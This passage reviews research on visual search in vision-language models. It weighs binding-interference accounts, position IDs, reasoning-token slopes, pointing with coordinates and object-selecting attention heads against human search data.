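In the noise model, cropping a display and enlarging it each improve accuracy, so it is easy to credit the wrong change when an experiment combines them. An observer with $d' = 2$ who has to say whether a display of 64 letters contains a red T is right 60% of the time. Cropping the display to 4 letters, always including the target when there is one, raises accuracy to 75% even though the letters look no clearer. Enlarging the whole display enough to raise $d'$ to 4 gives 89% without any choice of region. Doing both gives 96%. An experimenter who compared only the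 original display with the enlarged crop would see a gain of 36 points and could not tell how much came from either change.

A system that keeps only one region of an image must still choose the right one. If the observer with $d' = 2$ received 4 of the 64 letters at random, the crop would contain the target in only one in 16 of the displays that had a target, and accuracy would drop to about 52%. But cropping creates this need for selection, so it does not follow that the original model, which had all 64 letters available, failed because it could not select.

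Two of the earlier results separate these changes. Dahou and colleagues marked the odd object with a red box, without enlarging it or removing anything else, and most errors on photographs remained. Gemma 3's tiling enlarges every part of the image without selecting any, and it still brought a large gain on infographics. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but the Gemma 3 result shows that a large gain does not require selection.

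## Interference between objects that share features

A crop enlarges the target and removes distractors, and the best-known argument for selection is that crops help because they remove distractors. According to this argument, objects that share features interfere with one another when a model processes them together, and attending to one object at a time removes the interference. This is the binding problem from feature-integration theory, applied to vision-language models.

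### The binding argument

The argument has five steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

1. The model codes colour and shape separately, so a red T and a red L use the same code for red. Researchers have observed this in several open models, mostly with one object per image.
2. When the model processes many objects at once, these shared codes stop recording reliably which colour goes with which shape. This is an inference. It holds if the model simply adds the codes together, but visual tokens also carry information about position.
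3. The mix-ups cause the errors in crowded conjunction searches. Researchers have observed that errors increase with feature overlap. That the mix-ups produce the set-size effect is mostly an inference.
4. Processing one object at a time prevents the mix-ups. This is true by definition if the model fully excludes the other objects. Models do better when researchers split a picture up, but that result has other possible explanations.
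5. The model therefore needs a mechanism that selects objects. This is an inference, and it is the weakest step.

The Delft displays show why the argument is plausible. A model that kept only a list of the features in the picture, without recording which object has which, could find a yellow square only if the square added a feature to the list.

| Distractors | Features without the target | What the target adds |
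|---|---|---|
| Blue squares | blue, square | yellow |
| Yellow circles | yellow, circle | square |
| Yellow circles and blue squares | yellow, blue, circle, square | nothing |

The models made few errors in the first two searches and many in the third, although the question was the same and every distractor shared exactly one feature with the target in all three. Sharing a feature with the target is therefore not enough to make a search hard. A search becomes hard when both of the target's features also appear on different distractors, as the binding argument predicts. The noise account also predicts that the third search is harder, but only if, in the first two searches, the model works out from each picture which single feature it can rely on.

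### The study that applied the argument to models

*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, by Campbell, Rane and colleagues, applied this explanation to vision-language models. The group tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on flat and three-dimensional displays with 4 to 50 distractors. In the flat displays, the target was a green circle among red circles for the feature search and a green L among red Ls and green Ts for the conjunction search. In the three-dimensional displays, the target was a red sphere, placed among green spheres for the feature search and among green spheres and red cubes for the conjunction search. Each of the four datasets had 1,000 images, half of which contained a target.

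All four models were perfect in the feature searches, regardless of the number of distractors. In the conjunction searches, they were right about 90% of the time with 5 objects, and accuracy dropped substantially as objects were added.

Two details of the design weaken the comparison. First, the prompts told the models to describe each shape before answering, so they did not have to answer in a single forward pass, and some errors may come from writing a long list. Second, the models only had to say whether anything was green (or red, in the three-dimensional version) in the feature search, while in the conjunction search they also had to identify shapes. The experiment had no search for an L among Ts of the same colour, which would have shown how much of the drop comes from recognising the letters. The Delft study has such a condition for squares and circles, and the models did well in it,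 which supports the group's interpretation.

The group used further tasks to argue that feature overlap matters as well as the number of objects. In a counting task with 1 to 20 objects, accuracy was high up to about 5 objects and dropped sharply from 6. The models counted best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all objects were identical. Mix-ups between colours and shapes cannot explain the errors with identical objects, because swapping the colours of two red squares changes nothing. The models must have had trouble telling the objects apart, or lost their place while describing them one by one, as the prompt required.

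The scene description task is a more direct test. The models had to list the colour and shape of every object in scenes of 10 to 15 flat objects or 8 to 12 three-dimensional ones. The group measured the potential for interference by counting "feature triplets", sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. An example is a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. A model that mixes up their features may report a yellow X. Errors increased with the number of triplets as well as with the number of objects.

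Triplets may also help explain why blue circles made the Delft conjunction search harder for models. When the target, a yellow square, is absent, the plain version contains only yellow circles and blue squares, so no triplet of three different kinds of object is possible. Adding blue circles makes one possible, and the combination missing from it is the yellow square. This fits the tendency to answer "present" that Zhang and colleagues found in this condition.

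But the plain version produced many false reports without any triplets, so triplets cannot explain those reports. It is also unclear why a third object should be necessary, since a yellow circle and a blue square already supply both "yellow" and "square". "Feature overlap" can therefore mean several things, and explaining interference requires specifying which one matters.

In the last task, the models saw a source pair of objects that matched or differed in colour and in shape, and had to choose which of two other pairs matched or differed in the same way. Splitting the three pairs across three images raised GPT-4V's accuracy at reporting all colours and shapes from 85% to 100%, and GPT-4o's accuracy at naming a single feature from 86% to 94%. The group attributes the gains to reduced interference. But each pair also received its own set of visual tokens, so the result is open to the same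 doubts as the gains from cropping.

### What the similarity analysis measures

The four commercial models are closed, so the group could only infer from the models' errors that they use shared codes. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) looked for such codes directly in open models, mainly Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It compared a compositional code, in which a red T is a combination of a code for red and a code for T, with a conjunctive code, in which each combination has its own representation, unrelated to the others.

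Take red, black, T and L. Suppose a compositional code represents each letter as the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, all of the same length and at right angles to one another. The similarity of two letters is then half the number of features they share. The two codes predict these similarities:

| Similarity to a red T | Red T | Red L | Black T | Black L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional code | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
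| Conjunctive code | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doing the same for the other three letters gives a 4 × 4 grid of predicted similarities for each code, called a template. The researcher then measures the similarities between the model's vectors and correlates that grid with both templates. If the measured similarity is 0.6 for letters that share a colour, 0.4 for letters that share a shape and 0.1 for letters that share neither, the correlation is 0.97 with the compositional template and 0.84 with the conjunctive one. The second correlation is high because the two templates correlate with each other at 0.82.

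Haputhanthri and colleagues used all 16 combinations of four colours and four letters. They showed each combination alone at 81 positions and averaged the vector of the patch containing the letter over those positions. Then they calculated the similarities between the averaged vectors in each layer and averaged those similarities over the layers. The result had a correlation of 0.93 with the compositional template and 0.63 with the conjunctive one. The correlations were 0.83 and 0.56 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and 0.62 and 0.46 for Gemma 3 12B.

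A purely compositional code would also produce the 0.63, because the two templates correlate with each other at 0.63 with 16 combinations and the values used above. The figure therefore does not mean that Qwen2.5-VL also has a fair amount of conjunctive coding. If each combination also had its own component, as strong as the one for colour or shape, the two correlations would be about 0.97 and 0.80, so the measured values are closer to a code of separate features. A weak component for each combination could still be present, and later layers might amplify it.

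The analysis provides much less evidence about crowded displays. An image with a single letter contains no other object to confuse it with, and the letter's vector cannot pick up information from neighbours. Averaging over 81 positions also removes most of the information about the letter's location, which a model could use to keep objects apart. The correlation therefore supports the first step of the binding argument but does not test the second.

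Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, partly link such codes to errors. They extracted vectors for colours and for combinations of colour and shape from Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. To check that the models use these vectors, they replaced the "red" component of each token's activity with the same amount of "blue", and Qwen2.5-VL then described a red rose as blue. The more similar two vectors were, the more errors the models made in visual search, or the less confident they were. But similar vectors would also lower $d'$, so this correlation does not distinguish interference between objects from ordinary confusion between things that look alike.

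### Attention to the wrong letters

Haputhanthri and colleagues also measured attention in crowded displays of 50 letters: the target, 16 or 17 distractors with its colour, about as many with its shape, and about as many with neither. Qwen2.5-VL attended mainly to the distractors that shared a feature with the target. The researchers used 50 to 60 images, and they interpret the result as confirmation that binding errors arise from "attentional interference".

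The same result could reflect useful selection. An observer following Guided Search would also prefer letters that share a feature with the target and pass over the rest. To show that attention to the wrong letters causes errors, one would have to find more of that attention on trials the model gets wrong, or reduce it and see accuracy improve. Training the model to point to items one at a time shifted attention towards the target, but the training also changed how the model answers.

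### Keeping objects apart by position

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that a model can do some binding within a forward pass. They studied Qwen2-VL-7B with pictures of coloured shapes on a grid and a caption that described all but one of the shapes. The model had to describe the missing one. Activation patching, in which the researchers replaced the outputs of individual attention heads with those from another picture, suggested that the model works in stages:

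1. Heads mainly in layers 15 to 17 link each description in the caption to the matching patches in the picture, and so to a position.
2. Heads in layers 18 to 21 work out the position of the shape that the caption has left out.
3. Heads in layers 21 to 27 use that position to attend to the right patches and retrieve the colour and shape there.

The researchers call the internal signal for a position a position ID. It identifies an object without describing it, so a red T and a red L can use the same code for red and still remain distinct if their codes carry different position IDs.

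To test this, the researchers asked for the colour of a particular shape in a 2 × 2 grid and swapped the position IDs of two objects. An attention head matches a query with the keys of the visual tokens, so they changed only the keys. For objects at positions $A$ and $B$, they calculated the average difference $D_{A\to B}$ between keys at the two positions over many images, and then set

$$K'_A = K_A + D_{A\to B}, \qquad K'_B = K_B - D_{A\to B}$$

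Swapping the objects' position signals from layer 21 onwards led the model to give the other object's colour in 93 to 99% of cases. The swap was far less effective in earlier layers. This is much stronger evidence than an attention map, because changing the position signal changed the answer as predicted.

Position IDs were weaker when objects shared features. The researchers replaced the model's internal state at the last token in layer 18 with an average state. They computed this average from pictures in which the objects were more distinct and the missing object was in the same position. The table shows the percentage of missing objects that the model described correctly.

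| Grid | Distinct objects | Objects that share features | Sharing features, after the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99 | 89 | 94 |
| 4 × 4 | 79 | 59 | 70 |

The replacement closed about half of the gap in both grids. This is the best evidence for the third step of the binding argument, although it comes from describing a missing object rather than from search. The result may also overstate the role of weak position IDs, because the replacement in effect gave the model the missing object's location. That would help even if the model had failed for another reason, such as not keeping track of which objects the caption had listed.

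Shared features also explain only part of the drop in accuracy when objects are added. When the number of objects rose from 9 to 16, accuracy fell by 30 points for objects that shared features and by 20 points for more distinct ones. Some of the 20-point drop may still reflect overlap, since the 16 objects had only nine colours and nine shapes between them. The longer caption may also have contributed.

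Savietto and colleagues say that a model without serial attention will unavoidably blend features when a display has high interference. Qwen2-VL seems to avoid most of this blending, since it scores 89% correct for nine objects that combine only three colours and three shapes. Campbell is an author of all four of these interference studies, so independent replication would be especially useful.

### From interference to a selection module

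Interference would not show that a model needs a selection module if something else could reduce it. A code that represents objects more distinctly might do so. Campbell and colleagues argue that a compositional code is worth the interference it causes because what a model learns about red Ts helps it with other red things. With the 15 colours and 15 shapes in their description task, a compositional code needs 30 components, one for each colour and each shape, while a conjunctive code needs 225, one for each combination. They expect that training a model on such tasks could reduce binding errors only by removing the compositional code, which would harm generalisation. But a network can keep the separate features and add components for some combinations, so it does not have to choose between the two codes.

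The evidence on whether training helps is mixed. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on single-colour digits did not help it combine colour and shape, but those displays gave it no practice at combining them. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL to answer immediately on 2,000 conjunction displays of 50 letters. It became nearly perfectly accurate on displays with one target, apparently even for combinations that had not been targets in training. But it failed on displays with several targets, which should have been easier. A version trained to point to each letter before answering did not fail on those displays.

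Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that the model that answered immediately had learned a statistical shortcut. It might, for example, have learned to look for a single odd item, which works with one target but fails with thirty. This is a good reason to doubt that the model had learned to search in general, but it is weaker evidence of a limit on binding, because a display full of targets leaves little room for binding errors.

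Encoders may already keep most of the information that binding requires. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, define binding information as what a representation reveals about which objects are in a scene. If $O$ lists the objects present and $Z$ is the representation, the share of binding information that $Z$ contains is

$$\beta = 1 - \frac{H(O \mid Z)}{H(O)}$$

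where $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the objects before seeing $Z$ and $H(O \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. They estimated $\beta$ by training small networks, called probes, to read the objects from the output of DINOv2-Large, a vision encoder. Each image had 18 objects that shared six colours and six shapes. From the encoder's single summary token, the best probe recovered 48.5% of the binding information. From all the patch tokens, a probe with a simple attention step recovered 92.2%.

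In most vision-language models, the language model receives the patch tokens, so binding errors may arise when it reads the tokens rather than when the encoder produces them. Huang and colleagues caution that a probe may recover information that a model cannot use. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) reports that encoders learn which patches belong to the same object without any module for it, but does not show that this helps them with other tasks. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that this binding signal weakens with distance and separates objects of the same class less reliably, which could matter for a display full of similar letters.

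The successful probe did use selection. It gave each patch token a weight, and when the target object was present, that object's patch almost always got the highest weight. The heads that retrieve features in Qwen2-VL similarly attend to the patches of one object. In both cases the selection is a weighted average with learned weights, which requires neither a separate module nor a scan of the objects one after another. If interference makes selection necessary, learned selection within a forward pass may be enough.

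## Sequential processing in written reasoning and pointing

If objects interfere when a model processes them together, the model could instead process them one at a time. A vision-language model can work sequentially in two ways. Its layers run in order, so later layers can use what earlier ones computed, but the number of layers is fixed. The model also generates tokens one after another, and it can generate more of them for a crowded display.

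### Layers and written tokens

Filtering a display by colour and then checking shapes, which Zhang and colleagues consider impossible in a single forward pass, takes two operations whether the display holds 4 letters or 256, because a layer works on all tokens at once. A model that reads the picture before the question could find the red T like this:

1. In the early layers, each visual token comes to represent the colour and shape of the letter it covers.
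2. In a middle layer, the question's token for "red" attends to the red letters and collects their positions.
3. In a later layer, the last token attends to those positions and looks for a T there.
4. The remaining layers turn the result into "yes" or "no".

The attention formula shows how much the filter would help. Suppose a display contains one red T, 16 red Ls and 15 black Ts, and the red T scores 5 higher than every other letter. Without the filter, the target's attention weight is $e^5/(e^5+31) = 0.83$. If an earlier layer has ruled out the black Ts, the weight is $e^5/(e^5+16) = 0.90$. The filter helps a little, but a head that responds to both features can find the target without it.

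Trained models do chain operations in this way. Assouel and colleagues found three stages in successive groups of layers in Qwen2-VL, with each stage using the previous stage's result. A model can therefore filter first and check afterwards in a single pass, although the models in the Delft study may not have learned to.

If each check takes at least one layer, a single pass cannot check more letters in sequence than the model has layers, so a model with 40 layers cannot check 256 letters one at a time. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes this limit in terms of memory. A single pass has no memory that the model can rewrite as it goes, and intermediate tokens provide one. For simple tasks, the paper predicts that the number of these tokens will grow linearly with the length of the input or the output. Every written token goes through all the layers again, so a model with $L$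 layers that writes $n$ tokens before its answer can carry out up to $L(n+1)$ layer steps in sequence instead of $L$.

### Wick's reasoning slopes

Wick's study measures whether models write more reasoning when a search gets harder. The main experiment had 400 displays, 25 for each combination of search type, set size (4, 8, 16 or 32 letters) and target presence. Wick tested GPT-4o, o4-mini, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without reasoning. Wick instructed the models to answer with exactly one word, "yes" or "no", but the reasoning models could write reasoning of any length first.

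The human comparison uses 75,910 published trials from Wolfe's group. *Analyzing Response Times and Other Types of Time-to-Event Data* describes displays of 3, 6, 12 or 18 coloured bars in the group's conjunction task and about 4,000 trials per person. Nine people in one task and ten in the other would give about 76,000 trials, so the human data almost certainly come from trials with these bars. Wick matched the set sizes by rank, so 18 bars are paired with 32 letters.

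Every model was perfect in the feature search. In the conjunction search with 32 letters, GPT-4o scored 50% and o4-mini 54%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90% without reasoning and 98% with it, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also scored 98%, which is one error in 50 displays. Nearly all errors were misses, so GPT-4o must have answered "no" for almost every display of 32 letters, and o4-mini must have found only about 8% of the targets.

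The binding account does not easily explain these misses, because it predicts false reports like those the Delft models made in their plain conjunction search. Wick's weaker models may also have mixed up features but answered "no" whenever they were unsure.

In the feature search, reasoning grew by no more than 0.5 tokens per letter. In conjunction displays with a target, it grew by 2.76 tokens per letter for Sonnet 4.6 and 4.98 for GPT-5.5, which for GPT-5.5 is about 140 more tokens for 32 letters than for 4. The slope for o4-mini did not differ reliably from zero, and Wick describes its combination of low accuracy and flat reasoning length as giving up.

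The table gives the slopes in tokens per letter, with 95% confidence intervals, for the two strongest models. It includes GPT-5.5's slopes from a follow-up experiment in which the target was a black T among black Ls.

| Search | Model | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red T among red Ls and black Ts | GPT-5.5 | 4.98 (3.91 to 6.06) | 2.94 (2.12 to 3.76) |
| Red T among red Ls and black Ts | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 (0.34 to 1.46) | 0.07 (−0.02 to 0.15) |
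| Black T among black Ls | GPT-5.5 | 3.8 (2.0 to 5.5) | 12.5 (10.0 to 15.0) |

In the human benchmark, the slope is 2.8 times as steep when the target is absent as when it is present. In the models' conjunction search, the slope is steeper when the target is present. Wick concludes that the models do not check every item one by one before answering "no". GPT-5.5's token count supports this, because 2.94 tokens per letter is too few to write down the position, colour and shape of every letter. At most, the model could write a very short note about each red one.

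But GPT-5.5 does not always show the reversal. When it searched for a black T among black Ls, the slope was about three times as steep without a target as with one. Checking letters one by one predicts a factor of two, which is just within the confidence intervals. Without a target, its reasoning grew from about 80 tokens at 4 letters to 422 at 32. GPT-5.5 may search item by item when all letters have the same colour and stop much earlier when colours differ. Colour alone does not explain the reversal, because ignoring black letters should save effort whether or not the target is present.

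### Counting, tilted bars and answers without reasoning

In another follow-up, the models counted one to four black Ts among black Ls, in displays of 8, 16 or 32 letters. GPT-5.5 was right 99.3% of the time and Opus 4.8 96.7%. People tend to miss further targets after finding one, but the models showed no sign of undercounting. GPT-5.5 wrote more than 1,000 tokens on the most crowded displays, roughly ten times as many as Opus. A model has to keep searching the whole display after it finds a T, so GPT-5.5's long reasoning is consistent with checking the display in sequence. Wick argues that the models stayed accurate where people would lose count, but no one has tested people on these displays.

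The last experiment tested the search asymmetry between tilted and vertical bars. People find a tilted bar among vertical ones more easily than the reverse, but the models had the most trouble when all the bars were vertical and the question was whether one was tilted. GPT-5.5 made no mistakes, but used a median of 241 tokens on these displays, compared with 69 when it had to rule out a vertical bar among tilted ones. Its reasoning also grew by 7.0 tokens for each additional bar. Opus 4.8 answered only 51 of 100 all-vertical displays correctly, reporting a tilted bar in the rest, but got 96 of 100 right when all the bars were tilted. The question changed along with the bars, so the words "tilted" and "vertical" may have caused some of the difference.

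Opus 4.8 sets its own amount of reasoning. It wrote a median of about 5 tokens per trial in the conjunction search and 3 or 4 when searching for a black T among black Ls, which is little more than the answer. It still made no mistakes in the T search at any set size. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also got 90% of the largest conjunction displays right without reasoning. At least some models can therefore find a letter among 32 without writing out a scan.

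### What a token slope can measure

Part of GPT-5.5's slope might reflect longer descriptions of displays with more letters. Wick does not rule this out, but the feature search is a good control because its displays contained just as many letters and the reasoning hardly grew. The control isn't perfect, since identical black Ts are quicker to describe than a mixture of red Ls and black Ts. However, the all-black displays of Ls were about as uniform and produced a slope of 12.5 tokens per letter. Longer descriptions could explain the pattern only if GPT-5.5 describes displays mainly when it is unsure of the answer.

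A rising slope also does not require a check of every letter. Suppose that a share $q$ of the distractors looks enough like the target in the first pass to need another look, and that each look takes $k$ tokens. The extra reasoning for $N$ distractors is then

$$C = q\,k\,N$$

With $q = 0.1$ and $k = 30$, the token count rises by 3 per letter, which is about GPT-5.5's slope for conjunction displays without a target. As the display grows, noise makes more letters look like possible targets, and the model checks only those letters, one at a time. This resembles Guided Search more than an exhaustive scan.

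The stopping rule can also change the slope. A model might find the target early but then write a justification that lengthens with the number of similar letters it must compare. If it also answers "no" as soon as nothing stands out, the slope will be steeper when the target is present. Wick proposes this strategy as one explanation of the reversal and notes that testing it would require the reasoning texts. Wolfe (2016), in *Visual Search Revived*, urges similar caution about human search, defending slopes as informative but warning against using them simply to label a search "serial" or "parallel".

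Researchers also dispute whether token counts resemble human response times in other tasks. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, describe a study by de Varda and colleagues of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in text. Across seven reasoning tasks, the average length of its reasoning correlated with average human response time at 0.97. Within tasks, the average correlation was 0.57, and *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) gives a range of 0.34 to 0.89. Critics replied that models write long reasoning even for "2 + 2", and that two systems can have difficulty with the same problems without solving them in the same way.

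Hu and Wang tested two open models at low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. The correlation with human response times hardly changed, so they concluded that training had fixed how the models distribute their tokens. However, the setting barely changed the number of tokens in most tasks, which weakens this result. Their arithmetic comparisons are more convincing. Problems that people find harder, such as those that involve carrying or more numbers, produced longer reasoning in 47 of 48 comparisons.

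Other results suggest that the match depends on the task. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that a model's reasoning seemed to get longer as mazes became more complex when the mazes resembled the training data, but not when they were very different. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match between reasoning tokens and human response times for made-up words. A match could also arise because longer questions can make both people and models take longer, but *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) still found a correlation after correcting for prompt length. This problem should not affect Wick's study if all the images were the same size, since adding letters would then not lengthen the input.

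*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) suggests a better measure than total length, namely the shortest opening part of the reasoning after which a model can answer correctly. For a red T among 32 letters, one would stop the reasoning at different points and ask for the answer each time. If the model is already right at the start, the search did not need the remaining tokens. If the number of tokens it needs grows as letters are added, that growth is much better evidence of sequential work than growth in total length.

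### Where people slow down and models fail

Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, instead compared human response times with model accuracy. They argue that people handle harder pictures by attending to different parts in turn, which takes time, while models make errors because they lack this ability. If so, models should be least accurate where people are slowest. The group tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5-VL on three tasks:

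- In the geometry task, five of six drawings followed the same geometric rule, and the model had to find the exception. Across 37 rules, human response time and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.73.
- In the counting task, a picture contained one to eight shapes, which overlapped or lay apart and had the same colour or different colours. The correlation was −0.97.
- In the rotation task, the model had to say whether two letters were the same or mirror images, with one of them rotated. For rotations of up to 90 degrees, the correlation was −0.88.

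The last two correlations are weaker evidence than they look. They seem to be calculated from eight averages, one for each number of shapes, and ten, one for each angle. If people get slower and models get worse as the number or angle increases, the averages will correlate strongly whatever causes the models' errors. Overlapping shapes, for example, may be hard for models because the outlines merge.

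The next experiment tested whether written reasoning would help. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The middle two columns give results for the same four models with different prompts, and the last column gives results for o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

| Task | People | Baseline prompt | Prompt to reason in writing | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd drawing out | 78.2 | 66.9 | 68.5 | 76.2 |
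| Counting separate shapes, one colour | 98.7 | 85.0 | 89.2 | 95.6 |
| Counting separate shapes, different colours | 98.5 | 91.3 | 96.0 | 99.7 |
| Counting overlapping shapes, one colour | 69.9 | 43.9 | 41.3 | 43.9 |
| Counting overlapping shapes, different colours | 71.8 | 61.7 | 61.1 | 72.1 |
| Rotated or mirrored letter | 79.6 | 56.7 | 56.9 | 58.1 |

Budny and colleagues propose that written steps help only when the model can refer to each object in words. When the model was prompted to reason, counting errors for separate shapes of different colours fell by more than half, from 8.7% to 4.0%. When the shapes were the same colour, errors fell by just over a quarter. Written steps did not help with rotation, which is hard to carry out in words.

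The researchers call these gains causal evidence that models lack serial processing. The comparison with reasoning models is weak support for this, because those are different models and may also have better vision. They also state that reasoning training did not significantly improve counting of overlapping shapes, but their figures show a rise from 61.7% to 72.1% when the shapes have different colours, with confidence intervals that do not overlap.

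The point about naming objects also applies to visual search, although none of the three tasks was a search task. A model can count objects as "the blue one" and "the green one", but 16 red Ls have no distinct names, so to go through them in writing it must refer to each letter in another way, such as by its position.

### Lines, coordinates and pointing

Drawing on the image is a simple way to provide positions. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, added three horizontal lines to each image, numbered the resulting rows and told models to scan row by row. On flat conjunction displays with 20 to 50 objects, GPT-4o's average score rose from 0.48 to 0.73 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.34 to 0.66. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question instead of drawing lines helped GPT-4o less.

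The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy with and without a target, so a model that nearly always answers "no" scores low. A change in the decision rule could raise the score substantially. In the noise model, an observer with $d' = 2$ judging a single item scores 0.47 with a criterion of 2.5 and 0.84 with a criterion of 1, though its sensitivity is the same. The scanning order does not seem to matter much. GPT-4o scored 0.76 with columns instead of rows and 0.72 with a grid, so the benefit may come from dividing up the picture or from answering "yes" more readily.

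Haputhanthri and colleagues trained models to refer to objects by coordinates. One version of Qwen2.5-VL learned to answer immediately. Another learned to go through the 50 letters in a scene, writing the coordinates, shape and colour of each, and to stop as soon as it reached the target. Both trained on 2,000 scenes with at most one target each. In tests on scenes with 1, 2, 10, 30, 40 or 50 targets, only the second version coped with several targets.

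A scan that stops at the first target naturally gets easier with more targets. With $m$ targets among $N$ letters in random order, the average number of letters it has to check is

$$\frac{N+1}{m+1}$$

which for 50 letters is 25.5 with one target, 4.6 with ten and 1.6 with thirty. The pointing model therefore had to do less of what it had learned, whereas the model that answered immediately met a kind of picture it had never seen.

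The test scenes, as the paper describes them, always contained a target, so they could show misses but not false reports, the errors that binding failures should produce. These errors accumulate over a long scan. If a model mistakes 1% of distractors for the target, it will report a target in $1-0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$ of displays with 50 distractors and no target. When a target is present, the same mistake leads to a correct "true". Testing the claim that pointing eliminates binding errors in search therefore requires displays without a target.

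The counting experiment is stronger in this respect because a wrong count cannot be mistaken for a correct one. The researchers trained the models on pictures with up to 10 objects and tested them on pictures with 11 to 15. They also changed how varied the objects were between training and test. The version that pointed generalised well, while the version that answered immediately fell to 0% accuracy at the larger counts. Pointing also generalised better on photographs, but both versions had trouble there even with the counts they had trained on.

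Other variants tested which part of pointing matters. A longer prompt did not make up for answering immediately. The researchers also trained models to write only a row of dots before the answer, to describe each object with dots in place of its coordinates, or to give the coordinates after the description. Writing the coordinates just before the description worked best. Listing the objects in random order did not beat the usual order. Trends were similar in Gemma 3 12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B.

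More written tokens are therefore not enough by themselves. But the pointing version received far more information in training. For a scene without a target, its training data gave the position, shape and colour of 50 letters, while the other version's data gave only the answer "false". Some of the benefit of coordinates could come from this extra information rather than from working in steps.

The search displays always held 50 objects, so the experiment did not measure a search slope. The format would produce a slope anyway, because every object gets an entry of similar length. The length of the reasoning should grow in proportion to $N$ without a target and to $(N+1)/2$ with one. This slope would come from the training examples, so it would not explain why untrained models have a set-size effect.

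### Choosing the next object

To find the red T in one pass, the model has to give that letter more influence than all the letters that share a feature with it. If it instead lists the objects one at a time, it has to find the next object, keep its neighbours out of the description and keep track of which objects it has already listed. If the list follows a fixed order, the model can choose each object by position, whether or not it resembles the target, so it still needs to select by place but no longer by colour and shape.

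Without selection, extra steps would probably help little. People get a slightly different impression each time they look at a display, but a model's visual tokens stay the same while it writes, unless it can request a crop. At a later step, the model can learn something new about the picture only if it uses different visual tokens or uses the same ones differently. The rows of dots added steps without indicating where to look, which may be why they worked less well than coordinates.

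Sequential search requires selection, although attention heads may provide it without a separate module. Search by other methods may not require selection. Opus 4.8 found the T among 31 Ls without writing a list, so any selection it used must have happened within a few forward passes.

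## Attention heads that select objects inside the model

Outside researchers cannot inspect Opus 4.8's internals to see how it found the T, but several groups have searched models with public weights for attention heads that pick out one object among several. They found heads whose attention moves from object to object, and in some experiments redirecting those heads changed the model's answer. In most of these experiments the model had to point to, describe or read out something, so the results don't transfer directly to searching a crowded display.

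### Grouping in the vision encoder

A head can give tokens very different weights without selecting the object the question is about. Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in Vision Transformers Performs Perceptual Grouping, Not Attention*, argue that this happens in vision transformers, the type of network that most vision-language models use to encode the image. They reworked the attention formula and found that it amounts to relaxation labelling, an older computer vision technique that repeatedly adjusts the labels of elements to fit one another. This groups similar elements. In their tests on a family of vision transformers, attention did group figures by shared features such as colour. They also note that human visual attention involves feedback from later stages to earlier ones, whereas a vision transformer only passes information forwards.

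The way a head scores a pair of tokens shows where such grouping can come from. Leaving out the scaling factor, the score that token $i$ gives token $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = (W_q x_i)^{\top}(W_k x_j) = x_i^{\top}\left(W_q^{\top}W_k\right)x_j$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the tokens' vectors and $W_q$ and $W_k$ are the learned matrices that produce queries and keys. If $W_q^{\top}W_k$ were the identity matrix, the score would simply measure how alike the two vectors are, and each token would attend mostly to tokens like itself. Training can produce a very different matrix. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, analysed this product and found that early layers attend more to similar tokens in many vision transformers, especially those trained to classify images. But they point out that attending to dissimilar tokens can be useful too, because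 it supplies context.

In a search display, grouping would connect red letters with other red letters. The encoder normally processes the picture without the question, so grouping could not favour a red T on the basis of the user's request.

This argument does not extend to the language model's layers. The formula is the same there, but $x_i$ can be a word of the question and $x_j$ a visual token. A high score can then mean that the patch contains what the word describes, which would be selection in Wolfe's functional sense. A language model that writes several tokens is also not purely feed-forward, because the tokens it has written can change where the heads attend. Mehrani and Tsotsos therefore give a good reason not to expect the encoder to select the target, but little reason to rule out selection in the language model.

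### Search heads in Molmo

Molmo-7B is an open vision-language model trained to point. When asked to count the people in a photograph, it writes the coordinates of each person and then the total. Pointing makes models more accurate on some tasks with many objects. The training rewards only the correct text and does not specify where any attention head should attend. Haputhanthri and colleagues examined what the heads do while Molmo writes the coordinates.

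For each layer, they took the map of attention over the image at each token of an object's coordinates. They kept only the patches with more than 90% of the strongest weight and calculated the centre of what remained:

$$x_{cen} = \frac{\sum x\,A(x,y)}{\sum A(x,y)}, \qquad y_{cen} = \frac{\sum y\,A(x,y)}{\sum A(x,y)}$$

where $A(x,y)$ is the attention weight at that position. They then averaged these centres over the tokens that make up the coordinates. The result came closest to the written coordinates in layer 19, with larger errors in earlier and later layers. This measures where attention peaks but not how exclusive it is. A head that gave one person a weight of 0.10 and ten others 0.08 each would pass as attending to one person only.

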